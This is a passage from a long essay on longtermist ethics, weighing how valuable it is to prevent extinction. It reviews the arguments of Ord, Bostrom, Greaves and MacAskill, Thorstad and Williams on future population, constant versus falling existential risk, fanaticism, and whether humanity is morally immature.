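An advancement adds so little because it only replaces one year at today's level with one year at the final level. If the future lasted a billion years at the same levels, a one-year advancement would still be worth 9 units, while the enhancement would be worth 80 million. Preventing extinction works like an enhancement. Programme A raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 82/80, so it does as much good as making every future year 2.5% better.

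A change counts as a speed-up, gain or enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. A scientist who makes a discovery ten years before somebody else would have made it has only advanced progress. Farming began independently in at least five places, so Ord thinks the first farmers probably didn't speed up history permanently. The same problem affects attempts to improve people's values. If Programme B leads people to recognise an injustice in 2150 that they would otherwise have recognised in 2200, the improvement lasts for fifty years, however important it is. Ord thinks the case for a lasting enhancement is better when one set of values is about to be locked in, because improvements made before then could endure. Extinction meets this condition more easily because nobody can reverse it later.

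### Whether faster progress brings the end closer

A one-year advancement is worth 9 units only if humanity's end date stays fixed. If the end also comes a year earlier, the future loses a year at today's level and gains nothing, so the advancement reduces total value by 1 unit. The permanent 1% speed-up changes from a gain of 19,800 units to a loss of about 79,200.

Which calculation applies depends on what eventually ends humanity. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, divides the possibilities into two groups. The death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would come at the same time however advanced we are. Nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy might come sooner if humanity advanced faster. For example, if some technology were so destructive that humanity would always die out shortly after inventing it, reaching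 every invention a year earlier would mean dying out a year earlier.

Ord argues that historical evidence of progress making people healthier and freer can't establish that progress is good overall, because it can't show whether progress has also shortened the time we have left. Economists tend to miss the problem because their models let progress continue forever, so there is always another, better year to bring forward. Ord isn't arguing that progress is bad, and he adds in his chapter that skipping a year might also skip that year's risk of catastrophe, which could make an advancement worthwhile. People can also advance some kinds of progress more than others, for example by developing vaccines before the means to engineer viruses.

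In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, using his preferred model. But faster science might also let terrorists design pandemic viruses sooner. If such viruses cause deaths but never end civilisation, science still does more good than harm as long as they raise annual mortality by less than about 0.15%, and the forecasts he uses are well below that.

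The calculation becomes much less certain when Clancy includes extinction. His forecasts come from a tournament of 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. The annual extinction risk he derives from the specialists' answers is 140 times the superforecasters' figure. With the specialists' figure, one version of his model implies that we shouldn't accelerate science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The threshold is far higher with the superforecasters' figure, which Clancy leans towards. In either case, the adviser needs an estimate of V to assess a grant to speed up science.

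### How many people there could be

The usual argument that V is enormous starts from how many people could live in space. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, and every second of delay in settling it would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives. His larger estimate counts conscious computer simulations instead of biological people. He assumes that a civilisation could get 10^42 computations a second from each star and that a human mind needs about 10^17 a second, which gives 10^38 lives per century across the supercluster.

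Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should want technology developed as safely as possible, rather than as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years and our actions might delay settlement by decades at most, so whether humanity settles them matters much more than when. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million.

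On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only for the people it kills. Bostrom considers that loss roughly comparable to the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease. The view also gives some reason to develop technology faster, if it might arrive in time to extend the lives of people now living.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare the far future with a good way of helping people today. Bednets that protect against malaria save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To estimate the number of future people, they use scenarios such as these:

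- 10 billion lives per century on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^14 lives;
- settlement of the solar system, with 10^27;
- settlement of the Milky Way, with 10^36, or 10^45 if conscious digital beings are possible.

The largest scenarios dominate the average even if they are very unlikely. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number, but a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10^32. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also try 10^18, and 10^14 for readers who give no credence at all to space settlement or digital minds. They then estimate how many lives $100 would save, or do as much good as saving:

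| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining largest asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Research and policy on AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the two larger estimates, every row in the table beats bednets. On the smallest, only the AI row beats them by a wide margin, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They call the 0.1% figure highly conservative because expert estimates tended to fall between 1% and 10%, but they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence about what the money would achieve.

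All these calculations use the number of people a place could support as a guide to how many will live there. The philosopher David Thorstad counts this among the three mistakes he describes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Most demographers expect the world's population to start falling by about 2100, perhaps permanently, according to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a forum post about the paper. Geruso and Spears estimate that there will be no more than about 30 billion future people even if fertility settles at 1.8 children per woman. That is less than a three-thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate.

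Groups that have large families might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children often don't keep their parents' norms about family size, and that such groups would need centuries to gain a large share of the population. How many children people want is one of their held values, so the number of future people depends partly on how values change, which we can't learn from astronomy.

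### The value of survival if the danger never passes

Multiplying a small cut in extinction risk by 10^24 lives makes sense only if humanity can expect about that many future lives once it survives this century. It can't expect that many if every later century is as dangerous as this one. Thorstad (2022) shows this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

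Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives has the same value, v. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.512v and so on, which add up to 4v, so the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 such centuries.

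Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value, v, and then faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. So the programme is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means there is more danger to remove but less future to save. Programme A cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, so f is 10% and the programme is worth 0.1v. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.8% would be worth the same. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than v.

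In this model, a high risk of extinction does not make prevention more urgent, contrary to what many people assume. If the adviser measures the cut in percentage points, a higher risk even makes a cut of a given size less valuable. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

Thorstad tests whether other assumptions could restore the astronomical figures. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, Programme A is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much, it is worth 4.5v. With the same growth and a risk of 0.02% per century, a 10% cut would be worth about 5 million v, but nobody who thinks the risk is 20% can use that figure. If value doesn't grow and the risk is 20%, a programme that cut the risk by 10% in every century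 would be worth five-ninths of v, and one that cut it by 90% in every century would be worth 45v.

The same reasoning lies behind the other two mistakes that Thorstad's 2023 paper identifies, confusing the risk over all of history with the risk in one century and ignoring risks that a programme doesn't reduce. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that humanity has even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk per century is about one or two in a million. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one gives humanity an average of five more centuries, or 5 billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point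 is worth 50 lives.

Thorstad also reworks a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which Greaves and MacAskill used for their pandemic figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Under one of their models, this would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending protects only the present century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

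"Mistakes" is too strong a word for some of this. Bostrom's multiplication is about right if humanity will be nearly safe after surviving this century, and Thorstad himself says that such a hypothesis could restore the high values. The main disagreement is about whether the danger will pass.

### If the danger does pass

The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it gets v plus a future worth 0.9999v/0.0001, or 9,999v, for a total of 10,000v. Programme A raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points, so it is worth 200v, which is 2,000 times its value when the risk is always 20%.

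For a dangerous period that lasts N centuries, Thorstad derives a general formula. With s as the risk in each later century, a programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never be more than v. The second covers the safe future, and it shrinks quickly as N grows because humanity has to survive all the other dangerous centuries as well. For Programme A, the formula gives these values:

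| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, a humanity that survives this one has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen, so the 200v falls to about 3v. Even a later risk of 1%, though much lower than 20%, would limit Programme A's value to about 2v. The value is therefore astronomical only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low.

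In the table, each safe century also has the same value as the present one. If human values change so much that those centuries are worth only a tenth as much by the adviser's standard, the 200v becomes 20v.

### Evidence for and against a time of perils

There is some evidence that we are entering a dangerous period. In the tournament that Clancy uses, superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, and a 4% chance by 2100. Specialists gave 1.22% and 10.25%. But forecasts that stop in 2100 can't show that the danger will end. The usual reason for thinking this century is dangerous is that new technology has made us able to destroy ourselves. Thorstad argues that, by the same reasoning, later centuries should be even more dangerous because their technology will be much more powerful.

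People who expect the risk to fall have to explain why. Some hope that humanity will grow wiser. A 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic explanation. In its model, workers produce either ordinary goods or safety. Producing more goods raises the risk of catastrophe, and producing more safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra goods add less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a society that makes the best use of its resources moves more workers into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

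Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the time of perils. There is some evidence that rich countries are moving in the direction Aschenbrenner describes. Clancy cites research showing that a growing share of research and development spending goes to health, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. But this mostly shows that people will pay for their own safety, and they may be less willing to pay for safety that mainly benefits people born centuries later.

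Thorstad has two other objections. The first is that danger comes from consumption in Aschenbrenner's model, while most people who are pessimistic about this century worry about engineered viruses and artificial intelligence, where the danger comes from technology itself. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a technology that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to push one towards us. The second objection is that the model's good outcome depends on society choosing well. Every country benefits when another country pays to protect humanity, so each has a reason to leave the job to others.

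Spreading to other planets, another way people hope humanity will become safe, would mainly protect against natural risks. An asteroid, for example, is very unlikely to hit Earth and Mars in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Colonies on Mars would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence, and travellers could carry an engineered virus there. Settlements around distant stars would be much better protected, but building them would take many millennia, and the formula requires the danger to end soon.

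Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced artificial intelligence might end the time of perils by putting a single power in charge of the world. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay that criticises his work, suggests that a benevolent AI system in this position might neutralise the other threats to humanity. Such a power could raise V by making humanity safe. But if it could prevent extinction for millions of years, it could probably also keep one set of values in force for just as long, and if those values were bad, the long future could be bad too. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who hands control to an AI that shares his goals and governs for as long as civilisation lasts.

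### Doubts about a constant risk

Thorstad's critics also think it is unreasonable to be confident that the risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* starts from Stern's assumed 0.1% annual chance of extinction. That gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible. But if the rate never changes, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000, which the essay describes as much too low.

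Part of the explanation is that some dangers don't recur. An asteroid could hit in any century, so the total risk grows over time. But we might face the danger of developing superintelligent AI only once, and if we get through it, the risk may not persist. Such a system may also be impossible to build, in which case this danger never existed. Thorstad can answer that new one-off dangers may keep arriving as technology advances, and a long series of them would have much the same effect as a constant risk.

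The essay gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. With a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, Programme A is worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 20v. That is a tenth of what it would be worth if the adviser were sure the risk would fall, but still about 200 times what it would be worth if the risk were sure to stay at 20%.

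She has to distinguish uncertainty about how high the risk is from uncertainty about whether it will fall. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the risk is 20% in every century and that it is 0.01% in every century. The future is then worth about 5,000v on average, almost all of it from the low-risk case. But cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1v in either case, so it is worth only 0.1v on average. Programme A is valuable because of the chance that this century is dangerous and later ones are not.

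*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a December 2025 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes the point about uncertainty with much larger numbers. He supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before then. Together these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100, which makes little difference if the future might contain 10^52 happy lives. He adds that even a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years might create enormous value.

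One reader replied that this changes the argument for longtermism, which began with the simple idea that dangerous technology threatens a large future. The argument now also assumes that some technology can reduce every other risk almost to zero, and people who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to accept that. The reader seems right that the argument now needs this extra assumption, but anyone who gives it a 5% or 10% chance of being true still gets a large value for Programme A.

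### Effects that fade

Preventing extinction now has no lasting effect if humanity dies out soon afterwards. The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes this possibility in a more general model, in which later events can cancel the difference an action makes. This can happen because humanity goes extinct, or because later people would have brought about the same result without our help.

The *Summary* describes a version of Tarsney's model with very optimistic assumptions about space, in which humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light and fills every region it reaches. The volume it occupies then grows with the cube of time, but the chance that our action still makes a difference shrinks by a fixed percentage each century, which eventually outweighs any cubic growth. Under these assumptions, preventing extinction does more good than Tarsney's near-term alternative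 only if that percentage is below about 1.34%. If each new planet takes 1,000 years to settle before people move on, the limit falls to about 0.145%. At 1.34% per century, about a quarter of an action's expected effect remains after 10,000 years, but only about one part in 700,000 after 100,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to programmes that try to change values. If later generations have a 20% chance in each century of repealing Programme C's charter, the charter has about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years. Multiplying the programme's yearly benefit by a million years would then greatly overstate its value, even if humanity lasted that long.

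### Tiny chances of enormous value

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 spent on the early asteroid survey reduced the risk of extinction by about one in two quadrillion. Multiplying that reduction by 10^24 future people gives 500 million expected lives saved. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should make decisions this way, and critics call the willingness to do so *fanaticism*. Someone who always follows expected value would have to let a thousand people die for a tiny chance of a good outcome, if that outcome were large enough.

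Most people would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99.9% chance of saving a million. They would probably also trade that for a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion. Each trade looks reasonable, so it is hard to say where to stop, but after enough of them people have exchanged a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a tiny chance of saving a vast number.

The opposite policy also has problems, because there is no obvious limit to how large an outcome we can imagine. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* claims that the far future might contain infinite value, and that any chance of this outweighs everything else. A commenter objected that if we count such chances, every action has infinite expected value, since no action rules out an infinite outcome. The adviser then couldn't use expected value to choose between programmes.

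She may not need to settle the dispute to assess Programme A, which raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If there is a 5% to 10% chance that a long, safe future will follow, the programme has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 chance of bringing that future about. People buy insurance against less likely events. But these figures are invented, and real programmes may offer much less. On the estimates Greaves and MacAskill use for pandemics, spending $250 billion would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million.

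## Judging the claim that humanity is immature

Most of the calculations so far treat a future century as worth about the same as this one. Some writers expect later centuries to be better because they think humanity is still maturing. If they are right, V is higher than we would estimate from the present world, and the adviser should hesitate before letting our generation settle anything permanently.

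The comparison with a growing child combines four claims:

- *Youth.* Humanity has lived through only a small part of the time it could last.
- *Power.* Its ability to do damage has grown faster than its ability to prevent it.
- *Moral error.* Some of what it now finds acceptable is probably very wrong.
- *Improvement.* It can come to understand and behave better than it does.

Someone can accept any of these claims and doubt the others. For example, a person can be careful and kind at twenty, or reckless and no longer able to learn at seventy.

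### How young humanity is

Schell (1982) wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* that if our species destroyed itself, it would be "a death in the cradle". He was comparing six or seven thousand years of civilisation with the billions of years that life on Earth might still have ahead of it. In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, Ord places humanity in its adolescence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years and a typical species lasts about a million, which corresponds to being 16 in an 80-year human life.

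The age depends on the lifespan we choose. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years and calls present-day humanity an infant. On the 80-year scale, humanity is less than two weeks old if it could last 500 million years, and about eight minutes old if it could last a trillion. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books puts the age of our species at 300,000 years. With a lifespan of a million years, that would make humanity a 24-year-old adult rather than an adolescent.

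The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought that a young species probably won't last very long, and Sagan (1994) explains his reasoning in *Pale Blue Dot*. If we don't live at a special moment, there is a 97.5% chance that we are past the first 2.5% of humanity's history. In that case, humanity's future is at most 39 times as long as its past of 200,000 years, or about 8 million years. This is consistent with Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent, but not with comparing it to an infant that has billions of years ahead. Sagan replied that our time clearly is special, because we are the first species able to wipe itself out and to settle other worlds. He thought this made our short-term prospects worse than Gott had estimated and our long-term prospects better.

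Humanity's expected lifespan may be much shorter than its possible one. At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, humanity would have about four more centuries on average, so it would already be more than 99% of the way through its expected life. We also can't infer a species' character from its age. A recently evolved species of beetle, for example, isn't childish. The claim that humanity is young does show that it may have a great deal left to lose, and perhaps time to learn.

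### Power and the means to control it

Sagan supports the claim about power with a list of dates. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s. Scientists discovered only in 1974 that these gases attack the ozone layer, and a worldwide ban began to take effect about fifteen years later. People built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, but nobody understood what a nuclear war might do to the global climate until 1983. In both cases, people had the technology for about forty years before they learned of these dangers.

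Ord writes that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all", and that we lack the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which we could never recover. Sagan's dates are evidence of poor foresight. Poor coordination is a separate problem, since governments can foresee a danger and still each leave it for the others to deal with. Saying that we lack maturity only repeats the claim that we are immature, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

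Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that a more mature humanity would devote as much time and talent to governing new technologies as to developing them. This standard is easier to check. According to The New York Review of Books, the world spends less than a thousandth of one per cent of its income on preventing technological self-destruction, which is less than a hundredth of what it spends on ice cream.

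The history of CFCs is also encouraging, because governments acted fairly quickly once scientists warned them. The evidence suggests that people are much better at correcting damage than at foreseeing it. But the ability to correct damage doesn't help with the disasters Bostrom had in mind, because they allow no second attempt.

### Whether our moral beliefs are badly wrong

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably guilty of some enormous wrong without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means a serious, large-scale wrong for which many members of society share responsibility. American slavery qualified, because even people who owned no slaves shared the guilt by buying what slaves produced.

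His *inductive* argument starts from the record of other societies. Williams, who says he is no historian, thinks nearly all of them oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars and tortured prisoners. He suspects many of those responsible sincerely believed they were behaving well. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. They could see how much progress they had made but not how much remained, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. He also thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

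We can call the Romans mistaken about slavery only if we trust our own view of it, so their example can't show that all our moral beliefs are unreliable. It gives us more reason to suspect beliefs that few people have examined, or that excuse the people who hold them.

The *disjunctive* argument does not depend on history. Williams lists many practices that might be catastrophic, and a society can go wrong in opposite directions on most of them. If a human fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, then slaughtering 100 million pigs a year may be as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, then American culture has led about a million women a year to disrupt their lives by continuing accidental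 pregnancies when they had no moral reason to.

Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 such practices is not catastrophic, and that the questions are independent. The chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe, though we don't know which. Williams also allows for wrongs that nobody has thought of. His example is that each human brain might contain a second, subordinate mind that takes orders from the dominant one, which would mean that America has 300 million slaves.

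Williams considers these numbers conservative because a full list would be longer and some of the errors exclude each other. We can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently, so the chances of those two mistakes add up. But other errors are likely to occur together. Someone who wrongly believes that distance weakens our duties is probably wrong about both foreign aid and refugees. If the 15 practices form five groups of three, and the practices in each group are either all catastrophic or all not, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops from 54% to 23%. If the practices are independent but we should be 99% confident that each is not a catastrophe, the chance is 14%, which is still high for something comparable to slavery.

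Williams writes for people who believe that there are moral facts and that a whole society can be mistaken about them. A reader of *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a forum essay that borrows his title, objected that we can condemn a society only by some outside standard, and that no single standard is the true one. Even if this objection is right, a society can still go badly wrong by its own standards, as when people who already care about pain are mistaken about whether fish feel it.

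### Telling improvement from mere change

If humanity's moral beliefs are faulty, it matters whether later generations are likely to do better. We also need a way to recognise improvement, because moral opinions may change without getting better.

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that people invented moral rules to reduce the conflict that arose in small ancestral groups because members often ignored one another's needs. On his view, a change in the rules is progress if it makes them better at solving this problem. In his later work, he describes moral progress as moving away from problems rather than toward a known ideal. To decide whether something really is a problem, he asks what everyone affected would conclude in a well-informed discussion where each person took the others' interests seriously. A change in table manners solves no such problem, but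 the abolition of slavery clearly does, because the usual defences of slavery could not have survived a discussion in which enslaved people took part.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell list types of moral improvement rather than giving a single definition. People can follow sound rules more faithfully, reason better about moral questions, stop condemning harmless conduct, or recognise the moral standing of people and animals they used to exclude. Buchanan and Powell also distinguish changes that merely happen to have good results from changes that occur because people use their moral capacities better. For example, if a plague made slaves too expensive to keep, slavery might end without anyone learning that it was wrong.

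Both accounts rely on moral judgement, since they require us to decide which problems are genuine and which conduct is harmless. This is a problem if our judgement is as unreliable as Williams fears. But people can recognise some signs of improvement without yet knowing the right answer. A change is more promising if it followed the correction of a factual mistake, or came after people heard from those who previously had no voice, than if it spread through the killing of its opponents.

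Buchanan and Powell's explanation of moral progress also suggests that such progress is fragile. They argue that people tend to extend concern to outsiders when they are safe and fairly prosperous, and to withdraw it when they face disease, scarcity or hostile neighbours. A child who has enough to eat will normally grow up and won't become a child again after a bad harvest, but humanity's moral outlook could deteriorate if conditions worsened.

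Good ideas also have to reach the right people. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who can design a safer fishing net. Dolphins benefit only once the three combine what they know and somebody persuades the fishermen, or a legislature with power over them. So there is good evidence that humanity can improve, but much less evidence that it will improve if we just wait.

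### What follows from each claim

Suppose the adviser scores a future run on today's values at 40, one run on much better values at 100, and one run on much worse values at 10. Programme C's charter, if it works, guarantees 40. If she leaves the matter open and the chance of improvement is p, the expected score is 100p + 10(1 − p), which exceeds 40 only if p is above one-third. Williams's arguments give her reason to doubt that our values are the best available, but to justify rejecting the charter she also needs some confidence that later people will find better ones.

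The same numbers affect the value of Programme A, which is 0.02 × V. The programme is worth 0.8 units if values never change (V = 40), 2 units if they are certain to improve, and 0.2 units if they are certain to decline. Survival deserves extra weight as a chance to mature only if people are likely enough to use that chance well.

| Conclusion | Claims it needs |
|---|---|
| Take great care with acts that might end humanity | Power, with youth adding to what we could lose |
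| Avoid making today's values permanent | Moral error and improvement |
| Hold today's values with less confidence | Moral error |
| Give survival extra weight because humanity may mature | Youth, moral error and improvement |

Williams concludes that society should try to discover its mistakes sooner and stay flexible enough to correct them. Guarding against each possible mistake separately won't work, because the precautions often conflict. For example, a country that avoids fighting unjust wars may fail to rescue people from tyrants. His example of inflexibility is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have changed that. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been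 wrong.

He goes further and suggests that a hidden catastrophe would justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. He would consider more austere living, less privacy, and a medical system that put keeping people productive ahead of relieving the suffering of the old and dying, if these would speed up progress. He concedes that such measures might be among the wrongs that later people have to reverse. This seems a strong reason to begin with measures that require less sacrifice, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

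Schell warned against treating living people as bricks and mortar for a palace that later generations will occupy, and equally against valuing future people only as an audience for our achievements. Comparing humanity to a child encourages the first mistake, because it makes the present sound like preparation for real life. But even a child's happiness isn't valuable only as preparation for adulthood.

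### Where the comparison breaks down

When a teenager drives too fast, the same person makes the decision, risks the injury and may learn from it, whereas in humanity these may be different people. Nine governments control all the world's nuclear weapons, and most people have no say in how those weapons are used. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for looking at disasters from the perspective of humankind as a whole, which makes a genocide count as a merely local event. It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecological collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that other people now dread.

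This is a good reason to stop talking as if humanity had a personality, but the claim about power still holds if we apply it to institutions. If nobody is responsible for checking a bank's total risk, the bank can be reckless even though every clerk is careful. Schell complained that we have organisations to preserve almost everything we want except mankind. On this view, the fault lies in particular arrangements, and the people who run them are more to blame than a farmer in Malawi.

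Another difficulty is that we have no grown-up civilisation to compare humanity with, whereas we know what a grown-up person is like from meeting many of them. Sagan could only speculate about societies on other planets that had survived their adolescence. He also hoped that human settlements on different worlds would develop different standards and values, in which case there may be no single adult form. Kitcher's account partly answers this difficulty, since a city can replace its lead pipes without agreeing on what a perfect city would be like. The account explains how humanity can improve without a model of adulthood, but it doesn't support Ord's statement that "a vast and extraordinary adulthood awaits".

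Looking back, people can describe almost any change as growth. The imaginary citizens of the year 3000, who live contentedly under a common plan, might call our attachment to personal freedom an adolescent phase, while we might say they had lost something precious. The signs of improvement described above help here, because we can ask whether the defenders of freedom lost an open argument or were silenced. It also helps to say in advance which changes would count as decline, since someone who can't name any would call every change growth.

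A more serious reason to be suspicious of the metaphor is that it has been used to justify ruling other peoples. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended individual freedom but excluded children, and also "backward" societies in which he thought the race itself was in its "nonage", or under age. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aimed to improve them. Mill had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

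If all of humanity is immature, so is anyone who offers to act as its guardian, and Williams's arguments apply to them too. Applied consistently, the claim of immaturity therefore counts against giving any group unchecked power. It becomes dangerous when the people making it exempt themselves, as a foundation that pays for institutions to improve other people's values could easily do.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the idea of humanity's "potential", which often stands in for adulthood in these arguments. They think the study of existential risk began with a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the total view with strong longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that there is value in becoming something more than human. They trace this approach to Bostrom, who in 2013 counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches *technological maturity*,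 roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Like Ord's definition, this one covers a civilisation that merely stops advancing. Cremer and Kemp point out that this is true even if its people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years. *Endgame Philosophy* similarly complains that Bostrom's definition turns a posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation.

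Few people appear to hold this combination of views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but think it risky to let one unrepresentative view define what everyone should fear. They recommend studying the possible causes of extinction separately from the ethics of what kind of society would be best, and giving a wider public more say over which risks are worth taking.

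A defender of the definition can reply that putting two outcomes in the same category doesn't make them equally bad. A billion peaceful years would be better than extinction next week, even if both fell far short of what was possible. The criticism still succeeds against any argument that relies on the undefended assumption that advanced technology is part of growing up. It is a much weaker objection to Programme A, because someone who would be delighted with the billion peaceful years also has good reason to prevent extinction.

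### The argument without the metaphor

Readers can test the argument by restating it without "infant", "adolescent", "mature" or "potential", perhaps as follows. Humanity could last much longer than it has so far. A few governments can do irreparable damage, and some smaller groups may soon be able to. People have often discovered the dangers of a technology decades after they began to use it. Some practices that most of us accept are probably seriously wrong. People have corrected such wrongs before, usually when they were reasonably safe and the victims could make themselves heard. We should therefore avoid actions that would end humanity or prevent later people from correcting our mistakes.

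This version of the claim supports Programme A and counts against an almost unamendable charter, provided that later generations have a fair chance of improving on us, which means more than one in three with the scores above. It doesn't guarantee that things will get better with time, describe an adult state that humanity is supposed to reach, or give anyone authority over less mature people.

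## Forecasting how human values will change

The case against Programme C's charter depended on later generations having more than a one-in-three chance of improving on present values. To estimate that chance, the adviser has to forecast what people will care about. She needs the forecast whatever she thinks of today's values, because she should know what threatens them if they are right and what might correct them if they are wrong.

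### Mapping what could change

In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic study of the future of values. He aims to describe several possible futures, which planners call scenarios, with some idea of what would lead to each. He doesn't think anyone can predict the future of values precisely, because human history happens only once and people react to predictions about themselves.

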